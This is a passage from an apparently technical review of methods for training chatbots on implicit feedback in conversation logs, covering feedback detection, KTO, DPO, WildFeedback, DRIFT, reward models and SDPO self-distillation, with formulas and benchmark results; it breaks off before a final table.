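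A precision of 61% also means little unless we know what share of the messages contained feedback. In their breakdown for this test, Liu and colleagues give that share as 67%, so a program that flagged every message would have had 67% precision and 100% recall. If that share is right, GPT-4o-mini flagged 47% of the messages without feedback and only 36% of those with it, which is worse than guessing. But their scores for a version of the test that separates positive from negative feedback imply that only about a quarter of the messages contained feedback. Both shares cannot be right for the same messages, so the exact error rates are doubtful.

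Long conversations seem to make feedback harder to find. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini found 69% of the feedback when given only a request, the answer and the user's next message.

It also helps if users know they are supposed to give feedback. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a classifier that judged whether a user was satisfied with an answer. On one dataset, adding the user's next message to its input raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied cases, from about 75% to 95%. The next message helped less on data from a public deployment, where users did not have to explain what was wrong with a bad answer. There, it raised the classifier's balanced F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 64.8 to 71.2. This difference may be partly because the classifier was not trained on any of the deployment data.

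These are all old models. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted feedback using Qwen3-30B, a newer open model, and a stricter prompt with instructions to ignore normal conversation. They checked several other automated steps by hand but give no precision or recall for this extraction step. A 2026 model is probably better at the task than GPT-4o-mini was, but it's hard to say how much better without a test on conversations that people have labelled in full.

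### Messages with more than one reading

Some mistakes would remain even with an excellent detector, because the user's message doesn't always show what she thought of the answer.

A new request can look like a complaint. If the tenant writes "Now do one for my electricity company", she has probably moved on to a new task. But if she writes "Can you do it as a text message?", she may have wanted a text message all along, or she may be happy with the email and need both.

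She might also have changed her mind. Suppose she asks for a formal email, gets one, and then asks for something friendlier. Training the model to avoid the formal email would teach it to ignore instructions, because she had asked for one. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) studies cases where a user's new request conflicts with an earlier one and the user doesn't mention the change. Language models tended simply to carry out the latest request. When asked to classify such messages as an implicit conflict, an explicit revision or normal dialogue, they often chose normal dialogue. Carrying out the new request may well be what the user wants, but a developer reading the log needs to know that the earlier answer wasn't at fault.

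An answer can also be right but unwelcome. A tenant who learns that her landlord may keep the deposit might reply "That's ridiculous", and a detector could record this as an error without a correction. Refusals can be another example, since a chatbot may be right to refuse and still annoy the user. But Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the answers in both logs and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so they explain few of the complaints in these logs. Nobody has counted the other cases, such as accurate bad news.

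Detectors usually attach a complaint to the answer just before it, which can be the wrong one. If the tenant gets a good subject line and only then notices that the email above it has the wrong date, her complaint about the date counts against the subject line. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes this mistake. One message can also contain both praise and a complaint, as when a user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". Liu and colleagues found only 5 messages that fell into more than one category, and they kept a single label for each.

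A user's silence is even harder to interpret. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot of 2019, in which annotators found 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 instances of feedback. Users let most of the errors pass without comment, so an answer that drew no complaint is not necessarily a good one.

### Whether the feedback applies to everyone

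Even a correctly detected complaint may be useful only to the person who made it. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a question, the chatbot's answer and the user's feedback, and asked whether the feedback would improve the answer for another user with the same question. Feedback passed if it identified a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or crucial missing information. It failed if it was purely a matter of taste or depended on the user's own situation. The request to make the pasta recipe vegan therefore fails, while a complaint that the recipe never says when to add the pasta would pass.

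The 47.9% of cases that passed came from negative feedback in English conversations, since the researchers had already removed praise. To check the model, a human annotator reviewed 165 of its judgments and marked 86.1% as correct and 7.3% as incorrect. The annotator did not know enough about the subject to assess the other 6.7%. Excluding those, the model was right about 92% of the time. This is encouraging, but the annotator saw the model's judgment and reasons before deciding, which may have made agreement more likely.

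If the two rates held in the same log, GPT-4o-mini would find 359 of 1,000 pieces of feedback and about 172 of those would pass the test. The rates come from different logs and different extractors, so this only roughly illustrates how much feedback is lost.

The test can also discard useful feedback. Its prompt gives "Make it shorter" as an example of a subjective request, so the model has to check the tenant's original request to see that her complaint about length should pass. Her correction about two months' notice should fail, but it also shows that, for any user, the chatbot should ask about the notice period or leave a blank for it. The test loses this lesson because it can only keep or discard the user's words.

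### Signals from behaviour

Users can also react to a response without commenting on it. Liu and colleagues mention two earlier approaches that use such reactions. Pang and colleagues (2023) estimated satisfaction from simple measures such as the length of the user's reply, and Gao and colleagues (2024) learned from users' edits to a model's text. A long reply may be a good sign in small talk, where it suggests that the person is interested, but if the user asked for help with an email, it may be a list of what is wrong.

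Leaving is an ambiguous signal because satisfied and disappointed users both close the window. Copying is ambiguous too. If the tenant copies the text, she probably plans to use it, but she might be pasting it into another chatbot to have it fixed. Edits are more informative. If she changes "one month" to "two months" and sends the rest unchanged, she has shown which part was wrong and what should replace it, but the developer can learn from this only if the edit is visible to them.

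Coding assistants leave more traces of this kind. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes prompting a language model to propose ten features of a coding conversation that would predict whether the user was satisfied. The available signals include visible errors and actions in git, the software that programmers use to record changes to their code. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) proposes using mouse and eye movements as implicit feedback. Outside researchers can measure reply length in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but these logs contain only the text of the conversations, not a record of what users copied, edited or looked at.

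## Turning feedback into labels, rewrites and reward models

To use the feedback in a log, a developer has to convert it into a form that a training algorithm can use. The simplest option is to skip this step and train the model to imitate the logged answers, whatever the users thought of them.

### Imitating the logged answers

For the landlord conversation, this kind of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses two examples. The model learns to write the long email when it sees the original request, and the short email when it also sees the long one and the complaint. SFT minimises −log π(y | x), which makes every token of the logged answer more likely, including "one month", even though the user says in the next message that it is wrong.

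Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used the answers in WildFeedback, the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | After imitating the log |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 37.9 | 18.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 | 73.2 |
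| Arena-Hard v2 (maths and coding) | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 51.2 |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. The score here is the model's win rate, adjusted because LLM judges tend to favour long answers. Training the model to imitate the log halved this score and made the model worse on all the other benchmarks.

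Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote some of the answers, does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests. Users also expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. One training run isn't enough to tell which reason matters more. The team ran the experiment to check that their own method, self-distillation, was not just imitation.

Imitation can help a model that is weaker than the one in the log. Zhao and colleagues, for example, slightly improved a Llama 2 model by training it on WildChat. Small open models have since caught up with GPT-3.5, so the old public logs are less useful for imitation. A company that trained its model to imitate its own log would mostly be teaching it to write what it already writes, including its mistakes.

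### Good and bad labels

A developer can instead use the polarity of the feedback to label each answer. The landlord conversation then gives these training examples:

- **Input:** the request. **Answer:** the long email. **Label:** bad.
- **Input:** the request, the long email and the complaint. **Answer:** the short email. **Label:** good.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method for exactly this kind of data. Its name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory. The method starts from the log-ratio

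s(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π_ref is the frozen original model, as before. Each answer then gets a value v, which depends on its label:

- for a good answer, v(x, y) = λ_good · σ( β (s(x, y) − z₀) )
- for a bad answer, v(x, y) = λ_bad · σ( β (z₀ − s(x, y)) )

The loss is the average of λ − v(x, y) over all examples, using the λ for each example's label. Training minimizes this loss.

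The log-ratio s measures how much training has changed an answer's probability. It starts at zero, rises if the answer becomes more likely and falls if it becomes less likely. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An example's loss falls when a good answer becomes more likely or a bad one less likely. The factor β determines how strongly v responds to a change in s, and the two λs determine how much good and bad labels count.

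The remaining term, z₀, is the KL divergence between the current policy and the original model, averaged over requests. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains it through prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as their present wealth. Here the reference point is z₀, so a good answer has to become more likely by more than z₀ before its value exceeds half its maximum.

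Suppose that β and both λs are 1 and z₀ stays at 0. At the start, the long email has a value of 1/2 and a loss of 1/2. If training halves the email's probability, its loss falls to 1/3. Halving the probability again brings the loss to 1/5, and a third halving brings it to 1/9. Each halving reduces the loss by less than the one before, which limits how hard a single wrong label can push the model. That matters when the extractor makes as many mistakes as the ones described above. KTO also handles good and bad answers separately, which *MR-Align* (2025) credits with making it robust when one label is much more common. This helps with logs, where complaints far outnumber praise.

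Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this in 2024 with the feedback they had extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They first fine-tuned three models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,448 answers that users had praised. For each model, a human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The annotator preferred the fine-tuned model's answer in 69% of cases for the smallest model, 81.5% for the middle one and 77% for the largest.

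The pretrained models used for comparison were easy to beat because they had learned to continue text but had not been trained as chat assistants, so almost any chat data would help. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on random chats, it beat the pretrained version in 75% of GPT-4's comparisons, compared with 78% when it was fine-tuned on praised answers.

They then added bad examples with KTO, using only complaints that pointed out an error and discarding many of those to balance the data. The win rate rose to 79% with GPT-4 as the judge, and by three or four points with two reward models as judges. The labels probably contained some useful information, but the experiment is weak evidence about current practice, because developers now start from models that already chat well.

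### Pairs of answers and the DPO loss

Labels record whether an answer was good or bad but not what would have been better. A pair of answers to the same request can show the difference directly, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way of training on such pairs. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β s(x, y⁺) − β s(x, y⁻) )

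averaged over all pairs, with s as before.

This expression comes from the goal described in the opening section, which was to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. For any reward r, the policy that does this best has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy, r(x, y) = β s(x, y) + β log Z(x). In a common model of human choice, the probability that someone prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the loss. The developer can therefore train on the pairs without building a reward model.

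Suppose training doubles the probability of the short email and halves that of the long one, both for the original request. With β = 1, the implied chance that the user prefers the short email rises from 50% to 80%. With β = 0.1 it rises only to about 53%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two probabilities and the policy moves further from the original model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the preferred email becomes less likely, provided that the rejected email's probability falls by a larger factor.

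A log contains only one answer to each input. The tenant's short email was a response to her complaint, not to her original request, so most methods need a language model to write the other answer in the pair. The table shows what three methods would do with her complaint, with her original request as the input in each case.

| Method | Preferred email | Rejected email |
|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback, GPT-4o version | GPT-4o writes it from a summary of what she wants | The long email from the log |
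| WildFeedback, on-policy version | The model to be trained writes it from the same summary | The same model writes it without the summary |
| User-guided rewrites | Llama revises its own email using her complaint | Llama's email before the revision |
| DRIFT | The current model writes it after reading her complaint | The long email from the log |

### WildFeedback

WildFeedback uses GPT-4o for most of its steps. After GPT-4o finds a complaint, it summarises what the user wants, which here might be a short email that gives two months' notice. Shi and colleagues put this summary into the instructions for writing the preferred answer, along with a line saying that the response should be safe. They added the line because some users had asked for harmful material.

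The version in which GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers has 20,281 pairs. In the on-policy version, the model to be trained writes both answers, but small models were not good at following the summaries. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o check a sample of pairs against the users' wishes. It agreed that the preferred answer was better in over 70% of cases when GPT-4o had written that answer, but in only about half when a small model had. They discarded the on-policy pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model.

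Shi and colleagues trained three small models, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. They presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2026, but the models date from 2024. For comparison, they also used two versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of requests from instruction datasets, with answers that no user had reacted to. In the GPT-4o version, GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 20,000 requests and chose the better one. In the on-policy version, the model to be trained wrote five answers to each request and GPT-4o chose the best.

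The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Who wrote the preferred answers | Trained model | Before | WildFeedback | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 |
| The model itself | Phi 3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| The model itself | Llama 3 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
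| The model itself | Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

WildFeedback produced large gains and beat UltraFeedback in five of the six rows. The exception was Qwen 2 with GPT-4o's answers, so Shi and colleagues' claim that WildFeedback consistently outperforms UltraFeedback is a little too strong. Training on UltraFeedback alone also produced more than half of WildFeedback's gain in every row, so most of the improvement did not require a user's complaint. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the complaints either, because the two datasets contain different requests.

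The advantage was clearer on 540 WildFeedback requests from users who were not in the training data. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also saw a checklist of what the user had wanted. This test is closer to what a developer cares about, but the same model, GPT-4o, found the complaints, wrote the checklists and judged the answers. It agreed with human annotators on 57% of such comparisons, while the annotators agreed with each other on 63%.

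### User-guided rewrites

Jin and colleagues used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write the answers, revise them and learn from the revisions. They started with the WildChat messages in which a user tried again and gave some feedback. Llama had already written its own answers to replace the logged ones, and it now revised each in light of the user's next message. The revision became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.

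They also had a language model summarise each user's conversation history in a short description called a persona. For example, a tenant's persona might include her preference for brief, formal messages. They added this text to the input for DPO, so π(y | x) became π(y | x, p), where p is the persona. The model can then learn that one user wants brief answers without making every answer brief.

To test the trained model, they held back the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users with long histories. OpenAI's o3 then compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and judged which the user would prefer. Training raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%, and to 54.9% when it also had a persona to work from. In a smaller study, ten people compared answers and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

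The most useful comparison is with a model that wrote its preferred answers without seeing the original answer or the feedback. It reached 46.3% on the same test, so access to both added 5.7 points to a gain of 13.8. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses no user's history, the win rate rose from 20.9% to 35.2% with the feedback and to 34.7% without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding requests, the score rose from 21.3 to 51.2 with the feedback and to 50.0 without it. Users' comments helped with those users' requests but made almost no difference on general benchmarks. In other experiments, covered later, the content of feedback also often did not help.

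Filtering mattered far more. Jin and colleagues scored the revisions with Athene-RM-8B, an existing conventional reward model trained on preference pairs. They discarded every revision that scored lower than the original, then removed other low-quality pairs. Without this filtering, the gains shrank to 2.5 points on the test with real users' histories and 3.3 on the general benchmarks. The method therefore relied on a conventional reward model to select which of the users' complaints to use.

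They also tried the method on mathematics, using simulated users. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and had the simulated user point to a mistake without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This shows that a model can learn from being told only where an error is, if the location is correct. Real users may be asking because they can't solve the problem, so they will often point to the wrong place.

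### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need a stronger model to write answers or a reward model to rank them, though it does use GPT-4's labels of satisfaction and dissatisfaction from WildFeedback.

Training begins with 491 conversations in which a complaint led to a revision that satisfied the user. The landlord conversation would be one of them, with the short email as the preferred answer and the long one as the rejected answer. After this warm start, the method repeats the same steps:

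1. Take a logged answer that a user complained about and keep it as the rejected answer.
2. Show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, with an instruction to do better. Its new answer becomes the preferred one.
3. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then return to the first step with the updated model.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat. After two rounds of training on all of the roughly 11,000 complaints, the smaller model's score rose from 48.66 to 51.69. They report this rise of about three points as a gain of 6.23%, which is relative to the starting score. The larger model's score rose from 55.08 to 58.30.

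On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smaller model's raw win rate rose by 9 points, from 37.69% to 46.64%, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 3, from 39.73% to 42.72%. Longer answers may explain much of the raw gain. Training on the 491 pairs had already brought the length-controlled rate to 42.06%, so the two later rounds, which used thousands of complaints, added less than a point. On WildBench, the warm start had achieved little, and the later rounds produced most of the gain.

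Two rival methods, SPIN and iterative DPO, did worse. SPIN treats praised answers from the log as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. The smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.66 to 37.86 in two rounds of SPIN, and imitation failed again because even the praised answers came from old models. In iterative DPO, the current model wrote both answers but was given the complaint only for the preferred one. The smaller model finished at 46.17 when trained on all the complaints.

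Wang and colleagues explain the difference with the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the parameters. The gradient's size depends on the difference between two terms, one for each answer. If the same model writes both answers, they can become so similar that the terms nearly cancel and training stalls. DRIFT avoids this because the rejected answer stays fixed while the preferred one improves. Their proof that this training helps assumes that the new answer is better than the logged one reasonably often. That is plausible when a capable model's answers are compared with old ones from ChatGPT, but a developer would want to check it.

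It isn't clear how much the complaints contribute. DRIFT still beat its rivals when the model wrote the preferred answers without seeing the complaint, and Wang and colleagues describe the loss as small. The method also worked on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores replaced users' reactions, and the larger model gained slightly more there than from real complaints. Much of the improvement could come from preferring a newer model's answers to those of older ones. Rejecting logged answers at random, whether or not the user complained, would test this.

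### Reward models

Pairs cover only the requests someone has built them for. A reward model can score any answer to any request, including an answer the policy has just written, so a developer can use it during training.

Jin and colleagues built a version of this around users' histories. For each request, Llama generated 64 candidate answers, and Athene-RM-8B scored them using the user's persona. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO. If the tenant's persona included a preference for brief messages, a short email should score higher, even if she had said nothing about length. This allows training on conversations that contain no feedback.

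The reward model learned from annotators' preferences, though, and the logs supplied only the requests and personas. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 20.9% to 77.9%, but it reached 77.0% with the same reward model and no personas. The personas helped more with the 100 WildChat users, raising the win rate for personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0%.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained the reward model itself on users' reactions. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sort follow-ups in English and Chinese WildChat conversations into five levels. They discarded the neutral level and gave the others scores from 1 to 4:

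| Score | Reaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user rejects the answer |
| 2 | The user corrects an error |
| 3 | The user engages with the answer, for example by asking a related question |
| 4 | The user expresses satisfaction |

The landlord conversation gives the long email a 2 and the short one a 4. The full dataset has about 186,000 scored answers.

Explicit praise was scarce, at about 1% of a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, so Peng and colleagues looked for other signs of approval. They gave related questions a 3, and they relabelled about 12,310 neutral messages as positive because the user had approved of another answer on the same subject nearby in the conversation. The relabelling rule held in 90% of the 20 cases they checked. The rule for related questions is more doubtful. It may count a tenant who asks "Could you add a subject line?" as engaged, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues would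 count her question as negative feedback.

The scores have an order, but the gaps between them need not be equal. Peng and colleagues therefore train the model to estimate three probabilities: that the score ℓ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss for one answer is

−Σₖ [ 1(ℓ > k) · log P(ℓ > k) + (1 − 1(ℓ > k)) · log(1 − P(ℓ > k)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

where 1(ℓ > k) is 1 if the true score is above k and 0 if it isn't. For the long email, with a score of 2, the correct values are 1, 0 and 0. The reward is 1 plus the three estimated probabilities. If the model estimates 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the long email gets a reward of 2.4.

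Peng and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3, and tested whether each one gave the better of two answers a higher score. The larger model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores correct answers above ones that merely look better. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the larger model scored 86.0%, while seven of the eight conventional models scored higher, up to 95.1%. The conventional models were built on older base models, so the strong results may partly reflect the use of Qwen3.

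Reward models also did better when the same number of training examples came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues found the same for rewrites, where data from 1,268 users gave better results than a similar amount from ten users. This suggests that plenty of feedback from a few enthusiasts is a poor substitute for feedback from a broad sample of users.

To test whether the scores could improve a chatbot, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 requests from another dataset. They used online DPO, in which the model being trained wrote eight answers to each request and was trained to prefer the one the reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The chatbot's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the answers. When the original model wrote all the answers in advance,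 the average rose only to 58.6.

Comparing these methods across papers would be misleading because the papers report different starting scores for the same model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, Peng and colleagues report a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score of 33.1 and an Arena-Hard score of 55.7, while Jin and colleagues report 20.9 and 21.3. Differences in test set-up can evidently be larger than the gain from a training method.

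### What each route loses or adds

A polarity label drops the content of the feedback. The long email would get the same "bad" label if the tenant had disliked its tone instead. Training on that label would make the email's polite greeting less likely, along with the wrong notice period. The algorithm can learn that length was the problem only from many other emails, if the long ones are labelled bad more often.

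A rewrite uses the content of the feedback but also reflects the preferences of the model that writes it. If GPT-4o begins its version with "I hope this message finds you well", training rewards that phrase too, although the user never asked for it. GPT-4o's preferences can differ from the user's. When Shi and colleagues had it compare answers without a checklist of the user's preferences, it often favoured answers that had been written without those preferences.

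Rewrites can also include private information that the user gave only after the original request. The preferred email says "two months" because the model that wrote it was given the complaint, but the training input is the original request, which doesn't mention the lease. Training on this pair therefore rewards the model for stating a notice period that couldn't be worked out from the request.

A reward model repeats the errors in its labels on requests that no user has complained about. Peng and colleagues found that users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. They had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. The smaller reward model scored 90.4% on preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer with these corrections, and 28.5% without them. But the corrections made it worse on harmless requests, where the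 helpful answer is the right one. It chose that answer 72% of the time with them and 97% without them.

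## Learning directly from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that keeps the logged answer and calculates, for each token, whether the model would have been more or less likely to write it after reading the user's next message. Training then raises the probability of the tokens that became more likely and lowers the probability of those that became less likely. The method uses what the user wrote, which a good or bad label discards, and avoids the habits that a model introduces when it rewrites an answer. It also doesn't require a feedback detector, a second answer or a reward model.

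Kleine Buening and colleagues presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026. It adapts Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which several of them had introduced earlier that year. Distillation usually means training a small model to match a larger model's probabilities. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher is given extra information, which here is the user's follow-up.

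SDPO relies on chatbots' existing skill at revising a response after feedback, and tries to make the improvement permanent. If a user complains that an email is too long, the next version is usually shorter. But the complaint doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next person with the same request gets a long email again.

### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Take a triple (x, y, o), and let yᵢ be one token of the answer and h the tokens before it. The ordinary policy gives this token the probability π(yᵢ | x, h). To get the hindsight policy, the trainer adds the follow-up o to the prompt, describes it as a future message from the user, and tells the model to "use this to guide your answer". The same model then gives the same token a new probability, π(yᵢ | x, o, h). The token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

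A(yᵢ) = log( π(yᵢ | x, o, h) / π(yᵢ | x, h) )

It is positive if the follow-up makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question "Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Before the complaint | After the complaint | Advantage |
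|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |

The comma has the most negative advantage because that is where the model continued instead of stopping. Once it has written a comma, "water is wet" is a sensible continuation with or without the complaint, so the probabilities of the later tokens change much less. The six advantages add up to −1.03, so the complaint makes the whole answer about 0.36 times as likely as before. Unlike a "bad" label, SDPO makes the correct "YES" more likely and concentrates the penalty on the comma.

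### The training step

With a live chatbot, one round of SDPO goes as follows:

1. The model receives the conversation x, including the latest request.
2. It writes an answer y, and the trainer records the probability of each token.
3. The user replies with o.
4. The trainer runs the model over the same answer again, with o in the prompt, and records the new probabilities. The model doesn't write anything new.
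5. The trainer computes the advantages and adjusts the parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
6. The updated model answers the next request.

Another way to describe the update is that it reduces the divergence between the ordinary policy and the hindsight policy, added up over the positions in the answer:

Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, h) ‖ π(· | x, o, h) )

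The trainer treats the hindsight probabilities as fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the divergence by removing the complaint's effect on the teacher.

Suppose that after "YES" the model can only write a comma or stop. Without the complaint, it writes the comma with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.4; with the complaint, these become 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. The divergence falls to zero if the model learns to stop nine times out of ten without seeing the complaint.

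The average advantage of the two options is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81, or about −0.75, the same number with the opposite sign. This is why the two descriptions lead to the same update on average. The trainer can use the advantage of the one token the model wrote instead of comparing every possible token. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient on average, as long as the model being trained chose the token.

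The teacher has the same abilities as the student, which limits what this training can achieve. If a model can't fix a program even after reading the error message, its hindsight probabilities are a poor guide to better code.

### Unrelated follow-ups

SDPO keeps messages that contain no feedback and relies on the model to ignore them. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this by plotting the advantages for several illustrative conversations. In one, the chatbot wrote an email about a project and the user then asked, "What is 27*4?" The advantages were close to zero throughout the email, so the message would hardly have changed the model. In another, the user asked for a more formal email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" had large negative advantages.

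"Now do one for my electricity company" is harder to recognise as unrelated than a multiplication question, because it resembles the original request. If the hindsight policy then assigns more probability to an email to the electricity company, the word "landlord" will have a negative advantage even though the first email was fine. Similarly, if a user changes her mind about the tone, SDPO may penalise words that she originally asked for.

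Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated messages sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, mostly on tokens the model had been unsure about. New requests are common in real logs, so these small rewards could add up and make the model more confident in whatever it had written.

### Results on real conversations

The main experiment used the roughly 50,000 triples from WildFeedback's 14,000 longer conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues cut long histories to the last five messages and trained four small open models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo3. Each cell below gives the score before and after training.

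| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, SFT version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, DPO version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
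| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Every model improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval, and none collapsed as Qwen3-4B did when it imitated the logged answers. But many of the gains are tiny. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the Olmo3 DPO model's gain of 0.2 points is about one more correct response.

Qwen3-4B had the only very large gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but it lost 1.2 points in maths and coding, or 13% of its original score. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this loss a mild exception to their finding that SDPO doesn't harm other abilities. They chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, so tuning may explain some of its gain.

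The last row comes from a test with 14,000 random WildChat conversations, with no filtering for feedback. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, but by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and it got slightly worse at maths and coding. SDPO can evidently work even when much of the data is irrelevant, but selecting conversations with feedback improves the results.

### Training on another model's answers

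In these experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so step 2 did not happen as described. Each follow-up still refers to the answer that prompted it, but the small model may be learning to correct mistakes it doesn't make.

Suppose GPT-3.5 opens the landlord email with "I hope this letter finds you well" and mentions one month's notice four sentences later. SDPO compares probabilities at each position, given everything GPT-3.5 had written before it, so the small model learns how to handle the notice period after that particular opening. If the small model would have started with "Hi, I'm moving out in June", what it learned may not carry over, and the log contains no example of how it should continue from there.

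Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, put a limit on the resulting error for a closely related version of SDPO:

‖g_log − g_on‖ ≤ 2G · TV

Here g_log is the gradient from the logged answers, and g_on is the gradient the trainer would get if the current model wrote the answers. G is an upper limit on the gradient from any one partial answer. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of logged partial answers differs from the current model's. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. When TV is close to 1, the limit on the error is close to 2G, so the formula guarantees almost nothing about the direction of the update.

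Logged answers can also bias the estimate at individual tokens. The proof that one token is enough assumes that the current model chose it. If GPT-3.5 chose it instead, the trainer would have to draw a new token from the current model at each position to keep the estimate correct on average.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that training on logged answers is biased compared with training on the model's own. They tried to estimate the old models' probabilities by training a model to imitate the log, but this made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

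### An independent test

Li and colleagues also ran SDPO as a baseline for their own method. They trained two models on 15,000 interactions from WildFB, the dataset of WildChat follow-ups that Peng and colleagues built for WildReward. The last column below shows how often a WildReward model scored the trained model's answer above the logged one.

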